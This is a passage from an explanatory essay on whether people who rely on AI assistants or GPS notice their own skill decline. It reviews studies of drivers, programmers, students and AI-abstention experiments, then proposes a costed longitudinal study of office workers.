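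The research probably also helped people notice by prompting them to reflect, which nobody does for the office worker. Over the year, it included 24 interviews, five workshops and 52 think-aloud sessions, and some participants drew comic strips about their changing relationship with the AI. In one discussion, participants described near-misses that they had never connected with a loss of skill.

Dosimetrists may also get better feedback than doctors looking for adenomas, because someone who makes a plan by hand can tell that it is taking longer. A few participants created more feedback for themselves. One made at least one plan a week without AI, and another ran a weekly bet in which colleagues predicted the AI's plan before generating it. The office worker could do something similar by drafting a reply before she opens the assistant. She would learn how well she writes now, but to know whether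 she had got worse, she would need to compare the draft with an old email written without the assistant.

### Drivers three years later

Researchers have had longer to study satellite navigation. Dahmani and Bohbot (2020), in *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation*, tested 50 regular drivers in Montreal in virtual mazes without a navigation aid. In one maze, 12 paths led out from a central platform, surrounded by landmarks such as mountains and pyramids. People saw the paths in pairs and learned which path in each pair led to an object. The researchers then paired the paths differently. People who had learned where an object lay relative to the landmarks could still find it, but those who had learned to go left when they saw the pyramids often went wrong.

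Drivers who had used GPS more over their lifetimes had worse spatial memory. However, people who are bad at finding their way might use GPS more, and comparisons of heavy and light AI users have the same weakness. Dahmani and Bohbot argue against this explanation by pointing out that the heavier GPS users had not felt they had a poor sense of direction, but that relies on the drivers' judgment of their own ability.

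About three years later, the researchers invited all 50 drivers back, and 13 came. The researchers had not planned a second test, and many of the drivers were students who had moved away or were unreachable. The 13 had resembled the others at the start. Among them, those who had used GPS more in the meantime showed a steeper decline in spatial memory. But in a group of 13, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.55 to be statistically significant, so a small sample tends to produce either no finding or an exaggerated one. The drivers also estimated their hours of GPS use from memory.

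Both times, the drivers rated how dependent on GPS they felt, using statements such as "I feel anxious when driving without a GPS". These ratings measured how they felt at the time, not how much they thought their navigation had changed, so the study does not show whether the drivers whose navigation declined had noticed.

### Programmers who learned less

A person can also become dependent by never learning a skill. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested this with programmers who were learning Trio, a library of ready-made code that was new to them. According to Anthropic's summary, 52 mostly junior programmers had 35 minutes to write two features with Trio, and half could use an AI assistant. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%, with the largest difference on questions about finding errors in code. The AI group finished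 about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance.

The researchers watched recordings of the AI group and sorted most of its members by how they had used the assistant.

| How they used the assistant | People | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% |
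| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% |
| Began with a question or two, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 35% |
| Had it find and fix their errors | 4 | 24% |

The groups are tiny, and people chose how to use the assistant, so the table doesn't show that one approach caused better learning than another. But four participants went from asking questions to handing over all the coding within 35 minutes, a shift similar to the one the office worker made over two years.

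These programmers presumably all knew more about Trio at the end than at the beginning, so they had no decline to notice. Anyone in the AI group could truthfully say that she had learned something. To realise that she had learned *less*, she would need to know how much she would have learned without the assistant. The participants answered a short survey after the quiz, but Anthropic's summary doesn't report how much they thought they had learned. The quiz came straight after the task, so it doesn't show whether the difference lasted.

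*Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) reports a study in which researchers asked 55 students to recall a line of code from work they had just submitted, then asked again 48 hours later. At the second test, 12 of the 29 students who had used AI could not recall any line, compared with one of the 26 who had not used it. The students without AI had spent nearly twice as long on one of the tasks, which may partly explain why they remembered more. If the office worker remembers her assisted emails as poorly as the students who used AI remembered their code, she will have even fewer memories to draw on when she tries to recall how she used to work.

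In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), assisted work was again a poor guide to unaided ability. People solved logic puzzles alone, then with AI available, then alone again. Those who had asked the AI for help solved 3.42 items a minute in the final round, fewer than they had solved with AI. Those who had not asked solved 3.86. The people who asked may have been weaker to begin with, so this difference doesn't show that AI made anyone worse.

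### Two weeks without AI

*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined what people do when they need help and have no assistant, which tests of skill don't show. The participants were 625 American ChatGPT users, most of whom used it mainly for practical tasks. The researchers randomly assigned 306 of them to give up AI assistants for 14 days and the other 319 for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services, and the researchers checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from other devices.

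People in the 14-day group became less lonely than those in the one-day group, by 0.10 standard deviations, and the difference was 0.16 two weeks after the experiment ended. They also reported seeing more people in person. When the researchers asked them how their social lives had changed, about 42% of the answers described an improvement and about 42% described little or no change. In 7.7% of the answers, people said they had turned to others for something they would otherwise have got from AI. Some asked relatives for recipes or discussed ideas with colleagues.

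The experiment measured social effects, not skill. Participants did not work significantly longer or shorter hours, but the researchers didn't measure how much they got done or how well. The 14-day group reported feeling more competent at the follow-up, which might mean they had discovered they could manage, but their competence wasn't tested.

The accounts of asking other people also show that someone working without the assistant may still have help. If the office worker can no longer write a difficult email alone but a colleague will help her, she has lost a skill but can still do her job. A test taken alone would measure the loss of skill, while two weeks without the assistant would show how well she copes.

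Zhao and colleagues also compared reported use with ChatGPT records after the experiment. Two weeks after people could use AI again, the 14-day group reported using it considerably less than the one-day group. But among the 326 people who shared their records, the groups did not differ significantly in messages, sessions or time. People may have overestimated how much their habits had changed. Or they may have cut down on other assistants, which the ChatGPT records would not show. The estimates from the records were also imprecise.

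The experiment probably missed the most dependent users. To take part, people had to be willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which excluded anyone who would have wanted more money to do so. Among those who finished the study, 81% of the 14-day group fully complied, compared with 92% of the one-day group. More people dropped out of the one-day group, but their bonus for staying was less than $6, compared with $80 for the 14-day group.

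### What a sudden loss can prove

Outages and bans also cut off people who would never volunteer to give up AI. In spring 2023, for example, people in Italy lost access to ChatGPT for about four weeks after the country's data-protection authority objected to how OpenAI handled personal data. A researcher could compare how much work Italians produced before and during the ban, using people in a neighbouring country as a control group.

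If output fell in Italy but not in neighboring countries, the ban would be the likely cause. The fall would show that people had been relying on ChatGPT, but not that they had lost any skill. Suppose the office worker wrote 12 emails a day before she had an assistant and writes 20 a day with it, and the assistant then stops working for a day.

| | Before she had the assistant | With it | During the outage | The day after |
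|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her skill is unchanged | 12 | 20 | 12 | 20 |
| Her skill has fallen | 12 | 20 | 8 | 20 |
| She puts off four emails | 12 | 20 | 8 | 24 |

Her output drops sharply in all three cases. In the first, she has just gone back to her old speed. The other two look the same during the outage, and only her output the next day shows whether she was waiting for the assistant to come back. A longer ban would make waiting harder, but it would also give her time to get back into practice, so results from the first few days could differ from those from the last few.

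Steady output would not prove that she was independent either. She might have switched to another assistant, bypassed the block or worked late. Researchers would also need to know how good the emails were, because she could send 20 bad ones.

A sudden loss can reveal feelings that people had not expected. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) describes a study in which some users of AI companions grieved when an update changed the companion's personality. Their grief shows attachment, but not whether they had lost any abilities. To study skill, a researcher could survey users the day before and the day after a planned shutdown to find out whether they had correctly predicted how they would manage.

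### A test of whether people know

None of these studies compared a measured change in people's unaided ability with their own estimates of that change. To do so, researchers could recruit 500 office workers who had just started using an assistant. Every six months for two years, each worker would answer six emails alone and six with the assistant. Markers would score the replies out of 100 without knowing which were written with the assistant. Between the tests, software would log what the workers asked the assistant to do.

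After the last test, the workers would estimate how much their scores and their use had changed. They would have to do this before they saw any scores or logs, because someone who has just seen a chart of her own use can no longer say what she would have guessed. The office worker's results might look like this:

| | First test | Two years later | Measured change | Her estimate of the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
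| Score without the assistant | 70 | 55 | −15 | +2 |
| Score with the assistant | 80 | 80 | 0 | +5 |
| Gap | 10 | 25 | +15 | +3 |
| Emails the assistant drafts | 20% | 70% | +50 points | +30 points |

She has noticed more than half of the growth in her reliance but hardly any of the growth in her dependence. One person's results would prove little, so the researchers would check whether the workers whose gap had grown most also gave the highest estimates. If the estimates were right on average but unrelated to each person's own change, the workers would probably be repeating a general belief about AI. The researchers could also ask strangers to guess the changes from a short description of each worker's job, as Nisbett and Bellows did with the job applicant, and check whether the workers' own estimates were more accurate.

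This design would need a control group to show that the assistant caused a change, but not to find out whether people can report the change. To learn how much of the growing gap came from improvements in the assistant, the researchers could have workers write some of the later emails with the original version, if the company still offered it.

Six emails would not be enough to judge one person's estimate. If a worker's scores typically vary by 12 points from one email to the next, her average over six emails has a typical error of 12/√6, or about 4.9 points, and the difference between two such averages has a typical error of about 6.9 points. The researchers could be fairly confident that a worker whose average fell by 15 points had got worse, but a worker whose average fell by 5 might be right that she hadn't changed.

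#### Cost

At ten minutes an email, each session would take two hours. Five sessions with 500 workers would take 5,000 hours and cost $150,000 at $30 an hour. The workers would write 30,000 emails, and two markers who spent three minutes on each would need another 3,000 hours, or $90,000 at the same rate. The software and the researchers' salaries would add more. Specialists such as METR's programmers would cost far more. Testing only at the start and the end would cut the cost by more than half, but researchers would not learn when the change happened.

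#### Practice

People get better at tests they take repeatedly, so each session would need new emails of similar difficulty. Writing emails alone also gives workers practice at the skill that might be fading. The specialist who made one plan a week without AI did so for the practice. Like repeated surveys, the tests might draw workers' attention to changes they would otherwise have missed.

To measure these effects, the researchers could randomly choose half of the workers to take only the first and last tests. If this half averaged 55 without the assistant at the end and the other half averaged 62, the extra tests would have raised scores by about 7 points. The researchers could compare the accuracy of the two halves' estimates in the same way.

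#### Refusal

Some heavy users would refuse the test, as some of METR's programmers refused to work without AI. An hour-long test is easier to accept than two weeks of abstention, but refusals could still make the measured decline much smaller than the true one. Suppose 80 of 100 workers take the final test and their unaided scores have fallen by an average of 5 points. If the scores of the 20 who refused had fallen by an average of 20 points, the average decline for all 100 would be 8 points.

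The researchers should keep asking people who refuse the test for their logs and estimates. They could also offer people randomly chosen payments to take the test and record who accepts. If the office worker accepts $30 in the first year but turns down $100 in the third, she may have become less willing to work without the assistant, although she may just be busier.

A workplace could avoid much of this problem by making unaided work part of the routine. In the Polish centres, the date determined whether the software was on, so doctors could not choose to use it for every patient. A hospital that already records detection rates could schedule the software by date for two years at little extra cost, and ask each doctor every few months how their unaided rate had changed. It would have to be sure that patients examined without the software were no worse off, and it would need hundreds of examinations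 from each doctor to tell a real decline from chance.
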